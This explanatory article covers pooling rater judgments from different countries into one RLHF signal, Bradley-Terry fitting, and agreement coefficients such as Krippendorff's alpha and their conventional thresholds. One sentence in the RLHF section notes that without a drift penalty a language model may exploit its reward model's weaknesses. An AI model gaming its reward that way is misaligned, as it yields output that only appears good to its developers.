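# When to merge disagreeing human feedback from different populations into one training signal

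## How human judgments become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers apply it to a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. That earlier stage makes the model fluent but leaves many of its answers unhelpful or unsafe. People called raters read the model's answers and either pick the better one or score each on a scale. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and developers use its scores to train the first model further.

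More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgments of model answers. People from different populations, such as countries or language communities, often judge the same answer differently. Developers usually pool their judgments anyway, treating them as one body of data and deriving one training signal from it, meaning one label, score or reward that the model learns to match or maximise. Some researchers try to settle whether pooling is sound by borrowing a threshold from content analysis, a social-science practice in which trained readers code texts. There, data count as usable if the readers reach a minimum level of agreement. How much such a threshold can settle about pooling depends on how training uses the judgments and why raters disagree.

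### One item, two countries

In a hypothetical example, a user asks what to do about a job offer abroad that her parents want her to turn down so she will stay near them. The model produces answer x, which encourages her to take the job, and answer y, which gives most weight to her parents' wishes. Ten raters in Country A and ten in Country B read both answers. Eight raters in A prefer x, but only three in B do. The developers now have 20 judgments, 11 for x and 9 for y.

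The classic account of what comes next is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote good answers, which the researchers trained the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 pairs) and trained a reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards high-scoring answers.

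That last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before reinforcement learning began. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is imperfect, and that without the penalty the language model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better. No rater takes part in this step, so whatever the people in A and B thought about the job abroad reaches the language model only through the scores of x and y.

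Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still treats preferences as differences in a single score, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it provides no theory of whose preferences count.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

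P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x) is the reward of answer x to a given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1.39 for x gives 80%, the share in Country A, and a deficit of 0.85 gives 30%, the share in Country B. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, because only differences matter. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For the invented item alone, the best fit to the 20 pooled judgments is a lead of 0.20 for x, or 55%.

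The logistic formula assumes that all raters share one reward function and differ only by chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out its derivation as a random utility model. In this model, every answer has a true reward, and a rater perceives that reward plus a random disturbance and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption formally as the condition that a single function r exists for which the formula holds for every prompt and every pair of answers. Under this assumption, the fitted 55% means that any rater in either country would choose x 55% of the time, which describes A poorly and B even worse.

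One common fix gives each rater a reliability parameter β, so the probability that the rater prefers x to y becomes σ(β(r(x) − r(y))). A rater with a large β follows the shared reward closely, while one with β near zero chooses almost at random. Liu and colleagues point out that each rater usually gets a single β for all contexts. All raters also still share the same r. If raters in B regularly have the opposite preference on family questions, the model can give them a low β, which treats them as careless even though they are consistent.

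Pooled counts cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. If 11 of 20 people choose the same answer, all 20 could be nearly indifferent, or they could form two camps that are each fairly sure. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) state in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that without a record of who judged what, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same proportions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that rankings of three or more answers carry more information about the mixture than pairs do, but a loss function that handles each pair separately, as InstructGPT's did, does not use that extra information.

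*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the pooled score as a summary of an aggregation rule that the sampling scheme, label model and loss function jointly create. Recruitment alone can change the score. If the developers had hired 30 raters in A and 10 in B, with the same leanings as before, 27 of the 40 would prefer x, and its fitted lead would rise from 0.20 to 0.73.

### Three forms of pooling

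The crudest method is to keep only the majority label. If 11 raters prefer x and 9 prefer y, the label is "x is better", just as it would be if all 20 preferred x, so it records neither the margin nor the minority's view. Some pipelines also discard the judgments that agree least with the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three that agreed best with each other. It dropped the item if even those three were far apart, on the ground that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. This is a sensible protection against careless work, but when one rater in four comes from a population that sees an item differently as a group, the filter removes that population's judgment first.

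In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a single-winner rule leaves out. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysian participants saw three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority, and a single-winner rule would keep only one. But participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study shows that a single-winner rule discards answers most raters found acceptable. The participants' written reasons are better evidence than the 79% that those answers reflect distinct cultural or historical viewpoints.

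When raters give scores, developers can use the mean rating instead. The mean keeps some of the intensity that a majority label discards, but it loses the spread. An answer that everyone scores 3 out of 5 has the same mean as one that half the raters score 1 and half score 5.

The remaining form fits one reward model to all comparisons, using each judgment as its own training example instead of first combining the judgments on each item. In principle, this preserves an 11-to-nine split, because all 20 judgments become training examples. But it discards who made each judgment, because the reward model receives only a prompt and an answer. Often the disagreement was never recorded in the first place. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons because of cost. Their roughly 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed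 with one another about 73% of the time, so for more than one comparison in four, a different contractor would probably have produced the opposite training example.

The choice between these forms has measurable effects. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gathered ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and compared each result with the same model before this training.

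| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Lack of data may explain much of the bottom row's result, since raters differed on about 85% of the pairs and the full-agreement rule excludes all of those. It explains less well the gap between the mean and the majority vote, which both reduce each item to one rating. Dissenting ratings evidently carried information that the models could use. However, success was measured by lower toxicity, as scored by another language model, which is different from fidelity to what Americans or Germans wanted. Keeping every rating also still produced one model for both groups.

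### Four sources of disagreement

Whether any of these losses matters depends on why the raters differed. Some simply made a mistake. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and most of those who described errors blamed fatigue or shortcuts such as judging a text by its keywords. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of two large sets of comparisons, gives an example of how easily this happens. The prompt was for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead, and a rater who does not check may well prefer it.

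In other cases the item or the instruction is ambiguous. In one example from the same study, the model is asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server; in the other, it prints a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt.

Raters also use scales differently. Suppose one rater scores two answers 3 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 5. They agree on which answer is better, but Zhang and colleagues' rule for such scores would class the first rater's preference as slight and the second's as significant. Survey researchers have long known that some respondents avoid the ends of a scale and others favour them. Coarser formats hide this difference, but in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, two-point ratings reduced toxicity by only 0.198, compared with 0.242 for five-point ratings.

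Finally, raters may hold different values or know different things. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one rater may accept only 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another only 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Closer attention would not settle this disagreement, which Chua and colleagues use as an example of two answers that are each correct within their own frame.

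Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort disagreements between raters into noise, which developers should remove by correcting mistakes and clarifying the task, and signal, which they should record and analyse. When developers pool judgments, it matters at least as much whether disagreement is random or systematic. Random disagreement cancels out when they average over enough raters. Systematic disagreement, such as one country rejecting what another accepts, remains, and the average falls somewhere between the two countries' judgments. The causes of disagreement do not divide neatly into random and systematic. Ambiguous language, for example, can lead different groups to systematically different readings (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026). Raters in Germany and the United States who judge an explanation of the rules of football may split along national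 lines because they have different sports in mind, not because their values differ, and a clearer prompt would resolve the disagreement.

A real dataset usually contains all of these causes of disagreement at once. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets and found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these pairs by hand and often found several causes in one pair. Length was a cause in about 40% of cases, an underspecified task in about 20%, and errors in the answers in 14% for the first dataset and 24% for the second. These figures are uncertain, because three of the authors labelled causes independently and reached only moderate agreement.

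The remedy depends on the mix of causes behind the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining or filtering raters to address errors, and rewriting unclear instructions. They also relay a finding about annotation managers who treated low agreement as proof of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of raters, which doesn't make an ambiguous task clearer. Advice conflicts on disagreements about values. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions and a refined coding scheme as possible solutions there too, while Kraus and Kroll want the disagreement preserved. Tighter instructions suit a developer who wants raters to apply a fixed standard, but preserving disagreement makes more sense if the aim is to learn what people in each country prefer, because tighter instructions would defeat that aim.

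Asking the same rater again later is a cheap way to help separate the sources of disagreement. A rater who reverses their judgment was probably guessing or inattentive, whereas a stable judgment that others reject suggests a systematic cause. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, only 56 of which reported such a check.

### Three options

Developers who have judgments from several populations can still train on one signal, which would slightly favor x everywhere for the question about the job abroad. They can instead preserve the disagreement by keeping the individual judgments or by training on a soft label that records the 55–45 split. The soft label doesn't show how the countries differ unless the developers also record the 80–20 split in A and the 30–70 split in B.

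Another option is to keep separate signals, fitting one reward model to A and another to B, and decide later which to apply to whom or how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may supply too little data to train on. Their method doesn't use groups. It learns a small set of reward functions such that, for any two answers, the share of functions favouring one matches the share of raters who prefer it.

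## How agreement is measured and where 0.667 and 0.800 come from

Whichever option developers choose, they need to know how much their raters disagree. The obvious measure is the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgment. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because two raters who chose by coin toss would agree about half the time.

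Chance agreement also depends on how many categories there are and how often raters use each one. Artstein and Poesio give examples of both effects in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two raters who choose at random among three equally likely categories agree a third of the time. If 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other, two raters who guess at those rates agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. Zero agreement is also a poor reference point because, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, two raters are unlikely to disagree on every item unless they are working together.

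The usual repair is to work out what share of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the InstructGPT contractors picked the first and second answers in a pair equally often, their expected agreement was 50%, and correcting for chance turns their observed agreement of 73% into 0.46. Researchers have proposed dozens of chance-corrected coefficients, and a 1988 count found 43 for unordered categories alone. Many of them differ mainly in their definition of expected agreement.

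### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, published the coefficient now known as Krippendorff's alpha in 1970. Its starting point is disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two judgments of the same item. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the average difference between two judgments drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they disagree as much as chance would produce, and negative when they disagree more than that.

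*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into categories 0 and 1. The table shows how many items received each combination of judgments.

| | Owen chose 0 | Owen chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg chose 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg chose 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen differ on four items out of ten, so D_o is 0.4. Between them they gave 14 zeros and 6 ones. D_e is the probability that two of these 20 judgments drawn at random differ, which is 2 × (14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. They matched on six items, but five of those were items they both marked 0, the common category. Of the five items that at least one of them marked 1, they agreed on one.

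Alpha is calculated only from items with at least two judgments, so the many InstructGPT comparisons that only one contractor labelled would be excluded. If raters in Country A judge only A's prompts and raters in Country B judge only B's, the dataset can have a high alpha even though no item has judgments from both countries to compare.

Alpha also describes a set of items and isn't useful for a single item. In the example of the job abroad, the observed and expected disagreement would both come from the same 20 judgments, so alpha would be exactly 0, as it would be for a 19–1 split.

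Alpha also depends on how much the items differ. When the judgments are scores, Artstein and Poesio show that alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. Suppose raters' scores for the same answer have a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from terrible to excellent, the total variance might be 2.5, which gives an alpha of 0.8. If the answers are similar and the total variance is 1, the same level of disagreement gives an alpha of 0.5. Developers often collect feedback on several answers from one model, which may differ little in quality, so a low alpha could be due to the answers as much as to the raters.

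### Nominal, ordinal and interval distance

When raters use a scale, the choice of distance determines how much each disagreement counts. With nominal distance, any two different values are 1 apart, which suits unordered categories. Interval distance is the square of the numerical gap, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. Ordinal distance depends on how many judgments lie between two ranks. Ratio distance measures the gap relative to the size of the scores and only makes sense if the scale has a true zero.

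Krippendorff applies all four to one table, in which four raters score 12 items from 1 to 5, with a few scores missing. Forty of the scores can be paired with another rater's score for the same item. When every disagreement counts as 1, the observed disagreements total 4 and the total expected by chance is 15.6, so nominal alpha is 1 − 4/15.6, or 0.743. When each disagreement counts as the squared gap between the scores, the observed total rises to 8.67. The expected total rises much more, to 57.4, because random pairing would often put a 1 with a 5, while these raters mostly differed by one point. Interval alpha is therefore higher, at 0.849.

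Ordinal alpha is 0.815. It defines the distance between neighbouring ranks as the square of half the total number of judgments in the two ranks. Raters gave scores of 1 or 2 a total of 22 times and scores of 4 or 5 only eight times, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as 121 and one between 4 and 5 counts as 16. The same 40 judgments therefore fall below the 0.800 threshold under one definition of distance and above it under two others.

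The difference can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff demonstrate their software with an example in which five observers read 40 newspaper articles about a local election and rated how each portrayed the challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Some observers skipped articles, leaving 159 of 200 possible ratings. Two observers of the same article gave the same rating about 63% of the time, which yields a nominal alpha of only 0.48. But about 95% of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, and no article received both a 0 and a 3. Ordinal alpha, which counts smaller disagreements less, is 0.76.

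| Distance | 12 items, four raters | 40 articles, five observers |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.743 | 0.477 |
| Ordinal | 0.815 | 0.760 |
| Interval | 0.849 | 0.757 |
| Ratio | 0.797 | 0.662 |

The rating scale should determine the choice of distance before alpha is computed, because a researcher who tried all four distances and reported the highest alpha would in effect be choosing the result. When raters choose between two answers, every distance gives the same alpha because there are only two values. For five-point ratings like those Ali and colleagues collected in Germany and the United States, ordinal or interval distance is the natural choice. Interval distance assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but raters in different countries may not use the scale that way.

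### How certain an alpha is

An alpha from 40 articles is an estimate, so Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping to measure its uncertainty. They draw a random sample, with repeats, from the 239 pairs of judgments in their data, recompute alpha, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from 0.71 to 0.81. Of all the results, nearly 95% fall below 0.800, about 1% below 0.700 and 0.04% below 0.67.

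The data would therefore be almost certain to fail the 0.800 standard and almost certain to pass the 0.667 standard. Readers can't tell this from "α = 0.76" alone, and they would learn even less from being told that alpha is significantly above zero. Hayes and Krippendorff call a test against chance irrelevant here because nobody wants data that are merely better than random, and the useful comparison is with perfect agreement. Their interval estimates what alpha would be if observers coded every article from that week, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from recruiting observers in another country.

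### Rare categories

Suppose two raters check 1,000 answers for harmful content. Both flag the same ten answers, and each flags another ten that the other doesn't flag. They agree on 98% of the answers, but their alpha is only about 0.49.

Artstein and Poesio explain results like this with a short formula for two raters who use the rare category equally often. Write δ for the share of items that both raters put in the rare category, and ε for the share that one particular rater puts there alone. The chance-corrected agreement is

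δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

With δ and ε both at 0.01, the first fraction is 0.5 and the second is about 0.01. When flagged answers are very rare, the second fraction hardly matters, and the coefficient is close to the probability that one rater flags an answer the other has flagged, which is 0.5 here.

Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, because reliability requires raters to tell categories apart. In the example, a third rater who approved all 1,000 answers without reading them would match either of the others 98% of the time and catch no harmful answers. If the developers want to train a model to recognise harmful answers, 0.49 is the more informative figure. But a coefficient of 0.49 is a poor reason to throw away the whole dataset, since both raters independently approved 970 of the answers. Artstein and Poesio also note that when one category dominates, most labels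 can be correct even if the coefficient is low.

Rare categories also need a lot of data. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software manual, repeats a rule of thumb that every category should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each flag 2% of answers, they will flag the same answer by chance once in 2,500 answers, so five such agreements take about 12,500 answers. A category that covers 20% of answers needs only 125. By this standard, the 1,000 answers in the example are far too few, and the 0.49 is uncertain.

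### Cohen's kappa

Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters and unordered categories. Kappa corrects for chance as alpha does, but it calculates expected agreement from how often each rater uses each category, while alpha calculates expected disagreement from everyone's judgments together. Under kappa, a strict rater and a lenient one therefore have a lower expected agreement than two equally strict raters.

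This can matter a lot when raters come from different countries. Suppose a rater in country A accepts 80 of 100 answers, and a rater in country B accepts only 20 of those 80 and none of the others. They agree on 40 answers, 20 that both accept and 20 that both reject. Kappa uses each rater's own acceptance rate, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, and kappa is (0.40 − 0.32) / 0.68, or 0.12. Alpha uses the combined data, in which half of all judgments are acceptances, so chance agreement is about 50% and alpha is −0.19. By kappa, the two raters agree slightly more than they would by chance, although they gave opposite judgments of 60 answers.

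Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa for this reason. They argue that systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliability and should not raise a reliability coefficient. They add that kappa penalizes raters who use each category at the same rate as each other. Artstein and Poesio disagree with that criticism because observed and expected agreement come from the same judgments and do not vary independently. They also see a use for kappa, because a recommendation to buy a share is better supported when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst than when it comes from two optimists. But for the question of whether another rater would have produced the same data, they too recommend coefficients like alpha. A developer who plans to pool judgments from A and B faces this question, because pooling puts both A's leniency and B's strictness into the training signal.

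In practice the two coefficients rarely differ much. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment at length to build an example in which the coefficients fell on opposite sides of 0.80, and the values were 0.7995 and 0.8013. The gap shrinks as the number of raters grows. In their study with 18 raters, the coefficients did not differ until the third decimal place. The choice between them matters most for two raters with very different habits, such as one from each country.

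### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds 0.667 and 0.800 go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis and are not part of any of these formulas. Under the convention that grew out of the textbook, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below 0.667.

Krippendorff was more cautious about these thresholds than many who later used them. Artstein and Poesio quote his 1980 book as allowing only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and his 2004 edition, where he calls even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". In her 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf compared several proposals and concluded that everyone would accept 0.90 and that 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, but that there was great disagreement about anything lower.

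The minimum should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, and the customary values are meant for researchers who don't know that. Hayes and Krippendorff follow this approach in their election example. They calculate the chance of falling short of six different minimums, from 0.5 to 0.9, and which one applies depends on the research problem. On this view, a developer who collects feedback on medical advice should require higher agreement than one who wants to know whether users like bullet points.

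The thresholds reached language technology through a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta. Computational linguists were then starting to label meaning and the structure of conversations, which required far more subjective judgments than their earlier work. Carletta proposed measuring agreement with the coefficient K, which is nearly the same as alpha for unordered categories. She reported that content analysts generally regarded a K above 0.8 as good reliability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing "tentative conclusions". Her sentence, as Artstein and Poesio quote it, includes both thresholds but leaves out the condition about cost.

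According to Artstein and Poesio, the proposal has led researchers in the field to aim for agreement above 0.8 or, failing that, above 0.67. Their examples are schemes for labelling what speakers do in a conversation, such as asking for information or accepting a proposal. One scheme with 13 labels reached 0.83, another with 42 labels reached 0.80 and a third with 20 labels reached 0.90, so researchers assumed that all three were reliable. Artstein and Poesio describe deciding what counts as enough agreement as "little more than a black art" and add that a decade of experience had not settled the matter. Carletta herself later took up the separate question of whether the thresholds suit machine learning at all.

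Many medical researchers use a different standard, the labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977 for values of kappa: slight up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8, and perfect or nearly so above that. They generally consider values above 0.4 adequate. The same number can get very different labels under the two conventions, and a reader who sees only the label can't know which one the author used. The 0.76 from the election example is "substantial" by these labels, while Hayes and Krippendorff call it modest. The estimate of 0.46 for the InstructGPT contractors would be "moderate", and therefore adequate for many medical researchers, but a content analyst who followed their own field's convention would discard the data.

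### What the thresholds assume about raters

Krippendorff intended his thresholds for data collected under certain conditions. The raters must follow the same instructions and work independently. The items must be a random or nearly random sample of the material, and the raters must be ordinary enough that other researchers could find similar people elsewhere. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff adds that coders should be freely replaceable and that there should be enough of them to reflect the diversity of the people who will use the results. Lay raters in several countries who say which answer they prefer meet some of these conditions better than others.

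Independence is the easiest requirement to meet. People who rate answers alone at home have little chance to confer. Computational linguists have often done worse. Artstein and Poesio describe projects in which close colleagues of the researchers did the labelling, discussed hard cases or decided by majority vote. Krippendorff warns that such practices raise agreement without making the data more reproducible. Developers can similarly raise agreement afterwards by removing the judgments that agree least with the rest, as the makers of HelpSteer3-Preference did. An alpha calculated from the remaining judgments would be too high, because the others were removed for disagreeing.

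Developers can also draw a random sample of items, provided they decide what it should represent. With a sample of prompts from users in A, they can measure how well raters agree about what people in A ask. To learn about both countries, they need prompts from both, and raters in each country have to judge all of them. This usually requires translating prompts and answers, which costs money and can introduce differences that were not in the original.

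Common instructions are harder to provide. Everyone can receive the same text, or translations of it, though the effect of an ambiguous word in one translation could easily be mistaken for a national difference in taste. The larger problem is that an instruction to choose the better answer leaves each rater to decide what "better" means, whereas a content analyst defines each category and gives examples so that different people will read a text in the same way. All 20 raters in the example of the job abroad could follow the instruction exactly and still split 11 to 9. The low agreement would then not be evidence that anyone had misunderstood the task.

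Raters are not interchangeable when their populations differ. In the example, replacing a rater from A with one from B lowers the probability of a vote for x from 80% to 30%. Krippendorff requires coders to be both interchangeable and diverse. These requirements are compatible in content analysis, because good instructions lead people with different backgrounds to the same reading. They conflict when raters report preferences, because the better the raters represent A and B, the less one group can replace the other.

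Developers can get around this by treating every rater as a random draw from one international pool. Alpha then measures how much two random members of that pool would agree about an answer, compared with chance. But its value depends on how many raters the developers recruit in each country. Careless raters everywhere can also produce the same low alpha as two countries whose raters agree closely within each country but reject the other country's choices.

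## What passing a threshold shows about training data

A high alpha can be as ambiguous as a low one. Suppose two large panels of equal size, one in Country A and one in Country B, judge whether each of 100 model answers is acceptable, and yes and no are equally common overall. All raters agree on 80 answers, but on the other 20, everyone in A contradicts everyone in B. Two raters drawn at random differ on a contested answer half the time, so the observed disagreement over all 100 answers is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The expected disagreement is 0.50 because the judgments are balanced, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80.

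Now suppose the countries do not differ, every item has a right answer, and each rater independently gets 5.3% of items wrong. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or 0.10, so alpha is again 0.80.

Both datasets just reach the stricter threshold, but averaging corrects the errors only in the dataset where they are random. In that dataset, the majority of a large panel is right on practically all 100 items. In the two-country dataset, adding raters leaves the contested items at about 50–50, and the majority label depends on whether recruiters happened to find a few more people in country A or country B.

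An alpha of 0.80 limits how far the two countries can differ. If the groups are equally large and raters make no other errors, alpha is 1 minus the share of contested items, so 0.80 allows 20 of the 100 items to be contested and 0.667 allows 33. The limit is much looser when one group is small, because two random raters seldom come from different countries. If only 10% of raters live in B, people in B could contradict everyone in A on 55 of the 100 items and the dataset would still pass the 0.80 threshold.

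### What a model learns from random and patterned disagreement

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Dennis Reidsma and Carletta tested whether the thresholds Carletta had brought to language technology twelve years earlier suit machine learning. They trace 0.8 to Krippendorff's observation that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8, which he said holds only if the disagreement is random. Language technologists use hand-coded labels differently, to train a program and then to test it. In a real project nobody has the correct labels, so nobody can tell how far the program's measured accuracy is from its true accuracy. Reidsma and Carletta therefore used invented data, for which they knew the correct labels.

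They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a correct label, both with five possible values. They then corrupted the labels as a fallible rater might, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored its predictions against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and the correct ones. They repeated this for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

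When the corruption was random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because the corrupted labels marked some of its correct predictions as wrong. The network could learn despite the errors, even at very low kappas, because they contained no pattern. On yes/no items, for example, a model that is always right would match only 75% of the judgments of raters who err a quarter of the time.

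In the other condition, the simulated rater used the rarest of the five labels too often. Measured accuracy was too high at low kappas, because the network had learned the overuse and the test labels contained it too. With a very strong link between feature and label, this inflation appeared only when kappa fell below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link it occurred at kappas the field considers tolerable, and with a weak link it could occur above 0.8. Changing the amount of data or replacing kappa with alpha made no marked difference. A kappa of 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that data are safe to use when disagreement has a pattern, because the safe level depends on how well the features predict the labels. Reidsma and Carletta call the strength of that link in real data an open question.

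This simulation has one feature and two kinds of error, so its turning points do not carry over to reward models. It also assumes that each item has a correct label, whereas people in A and B may both be right about what they prefer. The mechanism does not depend on either condition, though. Suppose three quarters of the raters in the two-country dataset come from A, and a reward model learns A's judgment on the 20 contested items. It would match 95% of new judgments from the same mix of raters but only 80% of judgments from B, because it would get every contested item wrong for B. Developers can easily overlook this if they test on data from the same collection. For example, *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference, sets aside 5% of its own items for validation.

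Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether two raters' labels are related on only the items where they disagree. If one rater tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both correctly, their labels on those items will be related. The test fails for the most common kind of feedback, in which raters choose between two answers. When two such raters disagree, one's choice always determines the other's, whatever the reason for the disagreement, so developers need tests that compare groups directly.

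### Easy and hard items

In the two imaginary datasets, the disagreement is either national or spread evenly over all items. Many real datasets mix items that nearly everyone finds obvious with items on which raters guess. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) presents a simple model of this, in which all raters agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If the categories are equally common in both kinds of item, kappa estimates the share of easy items, so a kappa of 0.8 means that raters are guessing on one item in five.

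Suppose two raters label 1,000 items, use both categories equally often and agree on 900. Their kappa is 0.8, so about 800 items are easy and 200 are hard. If the raters guess on the hard items, they will agree on about half of them, so about 100 of the 900 agreed labels, or 11%, are due to chance. Allowing for random variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate with 95% confidence that the share is at most 13.8%. To lower that upper bound to 5%, the raters could disagree on no more than 33 items, which would give a kappa of 0.93.

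With five raters, the dataset fails the threshold but yields cleaner labels than the one that passes. If all five agree on 660 of the 1,000 items, kappa is most likely about 0.64, and by convention researchers would discard the data. But five raters guessing by coin toss would all agree only once in 16 times, so just 3.5% of the 660 unanimous labels are due to chance, or at most 5% with 95% confidence.

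Annotators' guesses on hard items can do more harm than the same number of randomly scattered errors, because hard items are likely to resemble one another. A model may then learn a false pattern from the guesses and apply it to easy items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report that some learning algorithms overcome this problem with more data, while at least one popular algorithm of the time could keep making such errors at a constant rate however much data it had. Preference data seem prone to the problem because complex or ambiguous prompts typically draw more disagreement, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

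The model's main weakness for feedback from several countries is its assumption that raters guess at random on some items. In the two-country dataset, 80 items are unanimous and 20 split down the middle, which is what large panels would produce if everyone guessed on those 20. Yet two raters from country A would agree on all of those 20. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing programs only on items that all raters agree on, because the others have no settled answer. That is reasonable when raters are guessing, but if the countries disagree, it removes every item that could show which country's judgment the reward model has learned.

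### The reliability of an average

Thresholds can also lead developers to reject data they could use. Suppose raters independently get 25% of balanced yes/no items wrong. Two raters then disagree with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, so alpha is 1 − 0.375/0.50 = 0.25. Content analysts would reject these data. Yet if 15 such raters judge each item, their majority is right about 98% of the time, because the majority is wrong only when at least eight of them err on the same item.

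Alpha describes a single rater's judgment, whereas the training label here is a combination of 15. For averages, a short derivation links the two. Suppose judgments vary partly because the items differ, with variance T, and partly because raters err, with variance E. The reliability of one judgment is the share of the variance that comes from the items, ρ = T / (T + E). Averaging k independent judgments leaves T unchanged and divides E by k, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/k). Expressed in terms of ρ, this is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

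ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Starting from 0.25, twelve raters give 3 / 3.75, or exactly 0.80. From the 0.46 estimated for the InstructGPT contractors, five raters are enough.

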